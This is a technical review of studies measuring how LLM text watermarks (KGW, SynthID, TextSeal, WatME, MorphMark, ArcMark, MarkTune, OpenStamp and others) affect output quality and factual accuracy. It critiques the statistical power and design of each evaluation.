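Most early work used perplexity to measure quality. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 14 watermarking algorithms tested on text completion with perplexity, and only one tested with a score from GPT-4. It classes 12 of the 14 as preserving quality. Ajith et al. and Rieff et al. later found that perplexity did not predict how much a watermark would reduce accuracy.

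### A language model as the judge

Singh and Zou (2023), in *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 instead of perplexity to judge text quality. They took openings of up to 50 words from 1,003 encyclopedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts. Llama 2 7B continued each opening twice, once with a KGW watermark (γ = 0.25, δ = 4) and once without. They gave GPT-3.5 both versions in random order, and it scored each from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including coherence, depth and accuracy, and chose the better one.

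The judge preferred the unwatermarked text in 67.4% of the pairs and the watermarked text in 25.5%, and called the rest ties. Ordinary resampling can't explain this gap, because two unwatermarked versions in random order would win equally often. Many of the medical comparisons lacked such a baseline. The gap grew with δ, and at a δ of 2 the judge had trouble distinguishing the versions.

The accuracy scores were the same in more than half of the pairs, and Singh and Zou concluded that accuracy stays generally consistent under a watermark. The test gives little support for that conclusion, because two equally fictional continuations would deserve the same accuracy score. The first 50 words of a news story don't determine the correct continuation, so a small model will invent names and figures with or without a watermark. The judge also had no reference text to check them against.

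The verdicts also depended on the judge. GPT-4 preferred the unwatermarked version in 75% of a smaller set of 200 news stories. As a judge, Llama 2 7B agreed with the GPT models only about half the time. *WaterJudge* (2024), which proposes a similar comparison method, warns that judges may favour text like their own.

Singh and Zou got almost the same result with EXP-Edit, although it should preserve the model's distribution. The judge favored the unwatermarked text in 67.5% of verdicts and the watermarked text in 25.3%. On scientific abstracts, it preferred the unwatermarked text 84% of the time. Singh and Zou took this as evidence that even "distortion-free" watermarks reduce quality in practice. But they ran EXP-Edit with one key and the default settings of its published code, so the cause could be that key or a difference in how tokens were sampled for the two texts.

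### *Mark My Words* and the case against perfection

*Mark My Words*, by Piet and colleagues, reached a much more favourable conclusion about KGW than WaterBench did. WaterBench measured the loss of quality at a fixed detection rate, whereas *Mark My Words* set an acceptable loss of quality, usually 1%, and measured how many tokens the detector then needed. Piet and colleagues argued that WaterBench had required detection in texts of under 10 tokens, which no scheme can achieve without badly damaging the text.

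One study tested more than 1,200 combinations of watermarking schemes and settings on 296 prompts for book reports, short stories and fake news articles. Llama 3 8B rated every answer for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. On Llama 2 7B-chat at temperatures up to 0.7, the best KGW settings kept the average rating within 1% of the average for unwatermarked answers, and the detector needed a median of 50 to 60 tokens to find the watermark at a 2% false-positive rate.

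Those settings were very strong. δ was 5, and the program added it before dividing by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.7 the effective boost was about 7.1. If a correct token has a probability of 95% and its rivals are split evenly between the red and green lists, this boost lowers the token's probability to about 3% when it is on the red list, and to about 50% on average over both lists. Yet the ratings barely changed. Book reports and stories may contain few tokens of this kind, but the small judge model may also have missed the errors.

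A 1% limit on the fall in the average rating leaves room for many errors. The unwatermarked answers averaged 0.90 out of 1. If the judge took 0.2 off an answer for each factual error it detected, new errors could appear in 4.5% of the answers before the average fell by 1%. If it detected only half of the errors, they could appear in 9%.

Tests with fixed answers did reveal losses. At settings that had seemed harmless in prose, KGW made Llama 2 give 5–10% more wrong answers on MMLU, and Mistral 7B 2–7% more. Piet and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on 300 programming problems from the APPS benchmark, at a temperature of 1. The pass rate was 17.5% without a watermark, 11% with KGW and 11.5% with Gumbel-max. With so few problems, chance could produce a difference of nearly 6 points, and both losses are only slightly larger than that.

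Gumbel-max probably lost accuracy here because its random numbers depended on the three preceding tokens, and the same three-token sequences often recur in code. The only schemes that matched the unwatermarked pass rate drew their random numbers from a fixed sequence more than 16 numbers long. The most efficient of these left a detectable watermark in only 28% of the programs.

Piet and colleagues used their results to argue against a strict requirement called indistinguishability. A watermark is indistinguishable if nobody without the key can tell the watermarked model's output from the original model's, however much they collect. KGW doesn't meet this requirement because it changes the token probabilities. They argue that this doesn't matter for prose, since KGW kept its ratings, needed fewer tokens for detection than the other schemes at most temperatures, and resisted simple edits at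 least as well.

For code and multiple-choice questions, however, they called indistinguishability crucial, because changing any token can make the answer wrong. This exception should be broader, since a copied date or drug name is as sensitive to a changed token as a line of code, even in an ordinary paragraph. Their case for relaxing the requirement is reasonable for stories, but weaker for any prose that people read for its facts.

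### The trial on Gemini users

The largest published test of a text watermark took place in Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues describe sending a random share of users' queries to a model with the SynthID-Text watermark and an equal number to the same model without it. They then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

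The trial used the two-candidate version of the tournament and left repeated contexts within a response unmarked, so in theory the watermark should cause no average loss of quality in single answers. The trial therefore tested a careful implementation, and its result does not apply to KGW or to tournaments with more candidates.

Across about 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01 percentage points higher with the watermark, and the share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two shares add up to 100%, so the differences should be the same size, but rounding may explain why they aren't. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that the difference in user-rated quality and usefulness was negligible, and Google later watermarked Gemini's responses.

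How large a factual loss such a trial could miss depends on how many users rate answers and how many of those users notice an error. The paper gives the number of responses but not the number of ratings. The table below assumes 10 million responses in each group and a thumbs-down share of 30%. The margin is the largest difference in that share that chance would usually produce. The last two columns show how many extra wrong answers could go undetected within that margin if a new error turns a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down one time in 20 or one time in 5.

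| Responses with a rating | Margin (points) | Hidden errors, 1 in 20 noticed | Hidden errors, 1 in 5 noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 25% of answers | 6% of answers |
| 1% | 0.4 | 8% | 2% |
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

If users rated 1% of responses and one in 20 errors changed the rating, the watermark could have made 8% of answers wrong without a statistically significant change in ratings. Users could plausibly miss this many factual errors, because someone who asks for a date usually doesn't know it. Many chatbot requests, such as a request for a poem, also involve no facts. If only a third of the queries were factual, the undetected error rate among those could be three times as high.

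The trial therefore neither contradicts nor supports the 2.7-point loss that Ye and colleagues measured on copied facts with a SynthID-style scheme. Under the same assumptions, a loss of that size would raise the thumbs-down share by about 0.14 points, a third of the margin, so the trial's results would have looked much the same with or without it.

Checking facts directly needs far less data than user ratings to detect a loss of accuracy. Suppose a watermark lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, and 5% of answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A paired comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the loss with about 4,000 checked pairs. If users notice one error in 20, detecting the same loss from thumbs ratings would take about 13 million ratings in each group.

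Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which raters judged correctness separately. Gemma 7B, an open Google model, generated watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Raters compared the answers and showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

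These comparisons are better evidence about facts than the thumbs ratings, but if 60% of them ended in a tie, chance could still shift the net preference by about 2.3 points. Raters also can't penalise a wrong fact unless they recognise it. In the study, perplexity and scores on automated benchmarks did not change significantly either.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that SynthID marks text "without compromising the quality, accuracy, creativity or speed" of generation, which is a broader claim than the ratings alone could justify. The theory supports this claim on average for the two-candidate version. The live trial supports the part about quality, as users perceived it.

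### Six thousand comparisons in five languages

Two years later, Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta published a more demanding human test in *TextSeal* (2026). They applied their two-key version of Gumbel-max to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model answered 2,000 questions in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, with and without the watermark. Three native-level speakers with postgraduate education compared each pair of answers without knowing which had the watermark, and the majority vote decided each comparison.

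The watermarked answer won 643 comparisons, the unwatermarked one won 620, and 4,737 were ties. A study can fail to find a significant difference because it is too small, so Sander and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a net preference of 5 points or more in either direction. They could rule it out overall and in every language except Arabic, where the result narrowly missed the threshold. The watermark was strong enough for the detector to catch 63% of the watermarked responses at a strict false-positive rate of 0.1%.

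Readers chose the better answer overall and did not rate correctness separately. The 90% confidence interval for their net preference runs from 0.6 percentage points against the watermark to 1.4 points in its favour. If readers noticed every new factual error and let it decide their vote, the watermark probably introduces errors into no more than 0.6% of answers. If they noticed only one in five, that limit would be about 3%.

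Some of the ties also provide little information about quality. Readers rated both answers bad in 1,157 cases, and in another 706 no two of the three readers agreed. The paper describes agreement as high because at least two readers chose the same option 88% of the time. In Japanese, the rate was 78%. With four options, random choices would produce a rate of 62.5%.

The model's reasoning was noticeably longer with the watermark, averaging 240 tokens compared with 207 without it, and the average rose in all five languages. Sander and colleagues attribute this to sampling variance, which is unlikely. Reasoning was capped at 2,000 tokens, which limits how much the lengths can vary. Even with the most variation possible under that cap, a gap of 33 tokens over 6,000 pairs is nearly three standard errors. The experiment used only one key, so the extra length may be specific to that key.

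### One key compared with five

Sander and colleagues tested accuracy directly on a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, with 12 benchmarks. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At a temperature of 1, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model scored 16.0% with the watermark and 15.8% without it at the lower temperature, and 13.7% with it and 15.5% without it at the higher one.

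HumanEval was the exception. Its score fell by 3.7 points, or about six programs, at both temperatures. Every program that failed only with the watermark used Python's `List` annotation without importing it, so the program didn't run even though its algorithm was correct.

To see whether such differences would last, Sander and colleagues repeated five of the benchmarks with five random seeds for the unwatermarked model and five keys for the watermarked one. The table shows the average accuracy and the standard deviation between runs. In the last column, the program sampled normally whenever the preceding three tokens had already occurred in the answer:

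| Benchmark | No watermark | TextSeal | TextSeal, repeated contexts unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 41.0 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 1.2 | 40.8 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 95.9 ± 0.3 | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 95.9 ± 0.3 |
| HumanEval | 97.1 ± 0.9 | 97.6 ± 2.4 | 97.8 ± 0.7 |
| MBPP | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.6 |
| MMLU | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 87.1 ± 1.6 | 87.8 ± 0.6 |

The loss on HumanEval disappeared when scores were averaged over keys, but scores on both HumanEval and MMLU varied more between keys than between seeds. This is expected in theory for a scheme that preserves the distribution only on average. Leaving repeated contexts unmarked removed most of the extra variation. Five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, but a provider that uses only one key has good reason to test that key.

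The repeat did not include SimpleQA, so it isn't clear whether the 1.8-point loss there was noise. On MMLU, the unwatermarked model scored 49% in the main comparison and 88% in the repeat, at the same temperature, so one of the two scores probably depended more on how the program extracted the answers than on what the model knew.

None of these benchmarks tests copying from a document, the task on which Ye and colleagues found a 3.9-point loss with TextSeal, so both results can be correct. However, the theory is more consistent with the smaller loss if the implementation is sound.

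In the same paper, ordinary Gumbel-max clearly hurt performance on mathematics problems. Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 5,000 problems at a temperature of 1, and kept the solutions that were complete, correct and free of repetition. They kept 2,400 without a watermark, 2,408 with SynthID, 2,352 with TextSeal and 1,991 with Gumbel-max. Chance alone would rarely change such a count by more than about 100.

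Repetitive loops caused much of the damage. When the watermark uses a single key, a model that starts to repeat itself tends to continue, because the random numbers repeat too. These loops have low perplexity, so a study that relied on perplexity would have rated them as unusually fluent.

### What developers have published

OpenAI tested a ChatGPT watermark years before it announced one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* relays a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the company was holding back a finished detector. By that account, internal documents rated the detector 99.9% effective, and the watermark did not affect quality because people could not notice it. But people don't notice most wrong dates either, so this reasoning, like the user ratings, can miss factual errors. The account gives no test design or scores for quality.

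OpenAI changed its policy on watermarking in October 2026. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that the company will add an invisible watermark to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* discusses the effect on output quality and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

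Google also uses its watermark outside the chatbot where it ran its trial. In the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a reply correcting an earlier answer confirms that text from the Gemini API, which other companies build into their products, is watermarked too. Many of those products extract data or call software tools, and no user sees the raw output or clicks a thumbs-down button when a value is wrong.

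As of early December 2026, no independent group seems to have published a paired test of factual accuracy on a current frontier model with its own deployed watermark. The Gemini trial involved a model from 2024 or earlier, and the newer experiments with published scores used open models such as Qwen3.5-27B. The main obstacle is that outsiders can't normally run the same commercial model with the watermark switched off. OpenAI's opt-in for API customers could remove this obstacle, because researchers could send the same questions with the watermark on and off and check the answers.

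## Watermarks designed to spare decisive tokens

Changing how a watermark treats one kind of token, and nothing else, can show whether the errors come from those tokens. If accuracy recovers while the detector still catches as many texts, watermarking those tokens must have caused the errors. SWEET tested this on code by exempting low-entropy tokens, and Ye and colleagues tested it on copied facts by protecting names, dates and numbers.

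Designers usually test their own schemes and choose the settings and the schemes they compare against, which can change the result. For example, SWEET beat KGW in its designers' tests on code, but not in the independent test on copied facts.

### A synonym on each list

A random split can put every good word for an idea on the red list. If "ocean" and "sea" are both red, δ pushes the model towards a worse word. Chen, Bian and colleagues prevent this by dividing synonyms between the lists. The scheme in Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *WatME*, works as follows:

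1. Before the model writes anything, the designers group whole words in its vocabulary into clusters of synonyms. One version takes the synonyms from dictionaries, and another asks Llama 2 for them. Rules filter out words that differ in tense, voice or number.
2. At each step, the program splits every cluster at random, sending a share γ to the green list and the rest to the red list.
3. It splits the remaining vocabulary so that the green list reaches its usual size.
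4. It adds δ to the green tokens' logits and samples, as KGW does.

The detector rebuilds the green and red lists from the same clusters and counts green tokens. With γ at 0.5, KGW puts both words in a pair on the red list about a quarter of the time, while WatME never does. A smaller γ weakens this guarantee. At 0.25, for example, the green share of a two-word cluster is only half a word.

Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 1.5 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained for conversation. They used GSM8K and TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. For TruthfulQA, two trained models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the score is the product of the two shares. These are the scores in per cent, with the detector's AUC in brackets:

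| Watermark | GSM8K, Llama 2 | GSM8K, Vicuna | TruthfulQA, Llama 2 | TruthfulQA, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 17.5 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| KGW | 5.6 (0.89) | 13.9 (0.79) | 48.2 (0.84) | 64.8 (0.74) |
| WatME, dictionary synonyms | 9.2 (0.90) | 14.8 (0.80) | 61.1 (0.88) | 76.9 (0.79) |
| WatME, Llama 2's synonyms | 5.8 (0.91) | 16.2 (0.78) | 50.4 (0.87) | 67.9 (0.74) |
| Unbiased | 10.2 (0.55) | 17.9 (0.55) | 41.4 (0.51) | 62.5 (0.49) |

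The dictionary version beat KGW in every column, and its detection was slightly better. Its gains of 12 to 13 points on TruthfulQA are too large to be noise. On GSM8K, it solved 47 more problems than KGW with Llama 2, which is also more than chance would explain, but its lead of 12 problems with Vicuna could be chance.

The gain in arithmetic is surprising because numbers have no synonyms. WatME leaves a correct "273" about as likely to be red as before, so any real gain must come from the wording around the numbers. That would fit the drift that Ye and colleagues measured. However, the version with Llama 2's synonyms works the same way but solved only three more problems than KGW with Llama 2. The benefit may depend heavily on the quality of the clusters. Two annotators rated both sets of clusters as usable but short of ideal.

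The unwatermarked scores are a doubtful baseline. The Unbiased watermark should preserve average accuracy, yet Llama 2's score on TruthfulQA fell from 88% to 41% with it, even though the watermark's detector did no better than chance there. With Vicuna, it raised the perplexity of ordinary web text from 10.8 to 19.9. Perhaps the unwatermarked model used a more cautious method, such as greedy decoding, while the Unbiased scheme sampled. If so, part of KGW's apparent loss could also come from decoding. The comparison between KGW and WatME is more reliable, because the two should differ only in how they form the lists.

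Chen and colleagues also had a chat model paraphrase 200 answers from each benchmark. On GSM8K, the AUC fell from 0.955 to 0.910 for WatME and from 0.885 to 0.745 for KGW. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 0.949 to 0.673 for WatME and from 0.924 to 0.528 for KGW. They argue that WatME does better because replacing a word with a synonym is less likely to change the token's colour.

Someone who set out to swap synonyms could probably erase WatME's signal faster than KGW's, because WatME deliberately puts synonyms on different lists. With a two-word cluster and γ at 0.5, replacing a green word with its synonym always produces a red one, while under KGW this happens about half the time. WatME's measured advantage must therefore have another cause.

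### Changing the strength at each token

WatME changes the lists but applies the same δ everywhere. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MorphMark*, keep the random lists and vary the strength instead. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It splits the vocabulary into equal green and red halves.
2. It adds up the original probabilities of all the green tokens. Call the total P.
3. If P is below a threshold, it does almost nothing. Otherwise it picks a strength r between 0 and 1, which rises with P.
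4. It takes a share r of the red tokens' probability and gives it to the green tokens, in proportion to their own probabilities.

If a correct token with a probability of 95% is red and the remaining 5% is split evenly between the red and green lists, P is only 2.5%, so the watermark leaves the token's probability close to 95%. KGW with a δ of 2 would lower it to 82%.

Wang and colleagues derived the rule from a theorem. They score each choice of r by a weighted sum of text quality and detection, and prove that the best r rises with P for any weights. They measure quality by the overlap between the original and watermarked probabilities. Like KL divergence, this overlap does not depend on which token is correct.

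The simplest version sets r to k × P, where k is a constant. If k is at most 1 and there is no threshold, this version preserves the model's distribution on average, because a green token with original probability p gains p × k(1 − P) and loses the same amount when the two lists are swapped and it becomes red.

When k is 1, the probabilities match those of the two-candidate tournament in the SynthID example. MorphMark may therefore protect accuracy largely because its gains and losses cancel out. The threshold further helps likely tokens by removing some of their losses while keeping their gains.

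Wang and colleagues tested a version in which r grows faster than P on HumanEval, with StarCoder2-3B, a small open code model:

| Watermark | Pass@1 | Programs detected at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | – |
| SWEET | 18.9% | 81% |
| EWD | 20.7% | 85% |
| MorphMark | 23.8% | 88% |
| MorphMark with EWD's detector | 23.8% | 92% |

The EWD row and the last row use the same detector and differ only in how the watermark chose tokens, which EWD does by KGW's rule. With the adaptive rule, the model solved five more problems and the detector caught 11 more programs. Wang and colleagues also measured detection on the programs themselves, which several other studies of code did not. But with 164 problems, chance could produce a difference of about 15 problems solved, so even SWEET's loss is inconclusive here.

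The independent test by Ye and colleagues was much less favourable to MorphMark, which lost almost as much accuracy on copied facts as KGW. This may be because short answers require a stronger watermark. Raising k pushes r towards its ceiling of 1, and a red token then loses nearly all of its probability whenever P is above the threshold. If the correct date is a red token with a probability of 70% and its green rivals have a combined 15%, a strong MorphMark with a lower threshold would almost ban the date, much as the hard version of KGW would.

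On three small OPT models, MorphMark generated text only 5 to 8% more slowly than KGW, and its detector needs no language model. After Wang and colleagues replaced 30% of the words with synonyms, the detector still identified 91 to 96% of the texts, compared with 81 to 83% for KGW. In very predictable text, however, P is usually close to 0 or 1, and the watermark leaves little signal.

Other designers adjust the strength using grammar, entropy or stored knowledge:

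- *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability* (2025) multiplies δ by a measure of how hard it is to predict the next part of speech from the preceding ones. The detector gives tokens the same weights and needs no language model.
- *Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models* (2024) marks only tokens above an entropy threshold, and multiplies their logits instead of adding a constant.
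- *WorldMark* (2026) multiplies MorphMark's strength by a factor based on stored world knowledge, which keeps certain tokens close to their natural probabilities. The detector still only counts green tokens.

A rule based on grammar can fail to identify the tokens that determine whether a statement is true. After "The capital of Australia is", the next word could grammatically be an adjective, an article or a name, so the rule might apply a strong watermark even though the answer has to be "Canberra".

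Multiplying logits protects against absurd words better than against plausible errors. Suppose the correct token is a red-listed date with a logit of 20, and the watermark raises green logits by 10%. An absurd green token with a logit of 2 gains only 0.2, while a plausible but wrong green date with a logit of 17 gains 1.7, almost as much as adding a fixed δ of 2 would give.

### Keeping the best of several answers

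Another approach leaves the watermark unchanged and discards bad answers. Verma (2025) developed it in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* after tests of two watermarking schemes on several models showed that watermarks can change how truthful, safe and helpful a model is.

Verma found that some watermarked models became more helpful but less safe ("guard attenuation"), while others refused too many requests ("guard amplification"). These changes remained after Verma controlled for the rise in perplexity. A few early tokens could plausibly cause such a change, because an answer that begins with "Sure" continues very differently from one that begins with "I can't".

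The remedy, Alignment Resampling, generates several watermarked answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that a separate reward model scores highest for qualities such as helpfulness. Verma found that generating two to four answers largely restored truthfulness, safety and helpfulness. Detection didn't get worse, presumably because every answer carries the watermark.

Choosing among several answers would also improve an unwatermarked model, so restoring the original score does not show that the watermark has become harmless. Suppose a watermark lowers the chance of a truthful answer from 70% to 60%. A perfect judge choosing between two independent answers from the watermarked model would find a truthful one 84% of the time, which is above the original 70% but below the 91% it would reach with two answers from the unwatermarked model.

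Resampling also doesn't show much about which tokens caused the damage, since it can remove errors of any kind. The recovery suggests that the watermarked models could still produce good answers. But if a strong green list forces the same label onto every yes/no question, all four candidates will contain the same mistake.

The method needs candidates that differ, so a provider using basic Gumbel-max would have to add randomness or change keys. Generating two to four answers takes two to four times as much computation, and running the reward model adds more. The reward model can also miss factual errors.

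### A hidden message without a green list

*ArcMark*, by Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, has no fixed boost for any token. It hides a message of several bytes in the text, such as a user ID, while preserving the model's average probabilities:

1. The key and the three preceding tokens determine a random arrangement of the vocabulary around a circle, as well as a random rotation.
2. The message and the rotation together determine a target point on the circle.
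3. The program favours tokens near the target, but only as far as it can while keeping each token's average probability over all rotations unchanged.
4. The decoder measures how close the tokens lie to the points that each possible message would have produced, and picks the message with the best match.

Gilani and colleagues tested the effect on three tasks with 2-byte messages. The first used 200 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model read the first 100 tokens of a passage and wrote 100 more, and a separate model then answered a question from the combined text. The second task was to complete 200 Python files, and the third was HumanEval with five attempts per problem. These are the scores in per cent, each with a standard error of about 3 points:

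| Task | Llama 3 8B, no watermark | Llama 3 8B, ArcMark | Qwen3-8B, no watermark | Qwen3-8B, ArcMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | 64.6 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| Code completion, exact match | 20.5 | 19.0 | 24.5 | 22.5 |
| HumanEval, pass@5 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the tests could easily have missed a loss. On HumanEval with Llama, the observed loss is 4.8 points with a margin of error of about 8, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 3. The average loss across all six comparisons is 1.3 points, with a margin of about 3.4. A paired, item-by-item analysis would narrow these margins. With two independent runs at 75% accuracy, reliably detecting a 2-point loss would take at least roughly 3,750 problems.

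The third condition, BiMark, is a rival scheme that also preserves the distribution in theory. With Llama, it scored 65.1% on HumanEval, 9.7 points below the unwatermarked score. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so Gilani and colleagues overstate the similarity when they describe the scores of all three conditions as comparable.

The SQuAD test is also weak because many of the answers probably appear in the first 100 tokens of the passage, which are not watermarked. The second model can find those answers even if the first model continues the text badly. A test of copied facts would require the watermarked model to write the answer itself.

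The theory gives a better reason to expect no average loss than these small tests do. But the experiments used a different key for each prompt, while a provider would normally use only one.

ArcMark is easier to detect in longer texts. With a 1-byte message and a 1% false-positive rate, its detector caught 97.5 to 100% of 200-token texts, but only 73 to 87% of 50-token texts. To test the effect of editing, Gilani and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into French and back with 30% probability. In 200-token texts by Llama, this lowered the recovery of 2-byte messages from 97% to 80%. ArcMark also has to solve an optimisation problem for every token.

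### Watermarks inside the model

Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a watermark that depends on the sampling code. Some designers therefore build the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. One method, GaussMark, adds random noise to some of the weights and later tests whether a text shows traces of that noise. Stronger noise is easier to detect but damages the model more.

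Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, start with weaker noise and strengthen its signal through training:

1. They add a small amount of secret noise to one group of weights.
2. The model writes sample texts, and the detector's score for each text serves as a reward.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn higher rewards, while a second term in the training objective penalises it for predicting human-written text poorly.
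4. The detector compares new text with the secret noise, using a copy of the original model.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, GaussMark's detector identified 79% of watermarked 200-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and MarkTune's identified 96%. MarkTune's text also had slightly lower perplexity than GaussMark's (5.04 compared with 5.16). Unwatermarked text had a perplexity of 4.92.

Zhao and colleagues compared MarkTune, GaussMark and a model trained to imitate KGW on three benchmarks. All three had negligible losses on MMLU. On GSM8K and the programming benchmark MBPP, MarkTune ranked first or second, though this doesn't establish that its loss was zero. Its advantage over GaussMark was largest on MBPP.

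The extra training could also change a model's abilities even without a watermark. Zhao and colleagues checked this by training an unwatermarked model on the same web text, and found no clear improvement in perplexity, repetition or similarity to human writing. Running this control on GSM8K and MBPP would have separated the effects of the training and the watermark on those tasks.

MarkTune's training took about 8 hours on four high-end graphics processors for the Qwen model and 13.5 hours for Llama 2 7B. After that, generating text takes no extra computation. On the Qwen model, MarkTune's detection rate fell to 85% after mild paraphrasing and to 55% after Zhao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the tokens with synonyms. The rate for KGW with a δ of 2 fell further after paraphrasing, to 37%, than after synonym replacement, which lowered it to 83%.

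*OpenStamp*, by Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, puts a green-list watermark into the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into logits. An added matrix groups states with similar meanings, selects from a fixed set of green lists and raises the logits of the tokens in the selected lists. Several lists can be partly active at once. Similar contexts get similar lists, which helps the watermark survive paraphrasing. After another model paraphrased the text, the watermark was still detected in 91% of the output from Llama 2 7B and 79% from Mistral 7B.

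This design could be risky for yes/no questions. If every BoolQ prompt ends the same way, the model's internal states may be similar enough to select the same green list each time, as happened with KGW. Bakshi and colleagues found no statistically detectable loss on BoolQ, HellaSwag or ARC-Challenge. But a given green list often includes both answers or neither, so a test with only a few keys could miss the problem. On ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 test questions, a comparison based on standard errors could also miss a loss of about 4 points.

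OpenStamp's watermark did raise perplexity, from 6.2 to 7.1 on Phi-4 and from 20.3 to 29.9 on the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B. The detector has to run the language model, and the developer must keep the original last layer secret, so OpenStamp can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. Testing BoolQ with many more keys would take fairly little compute, because the model only has to score two short answers to each question.
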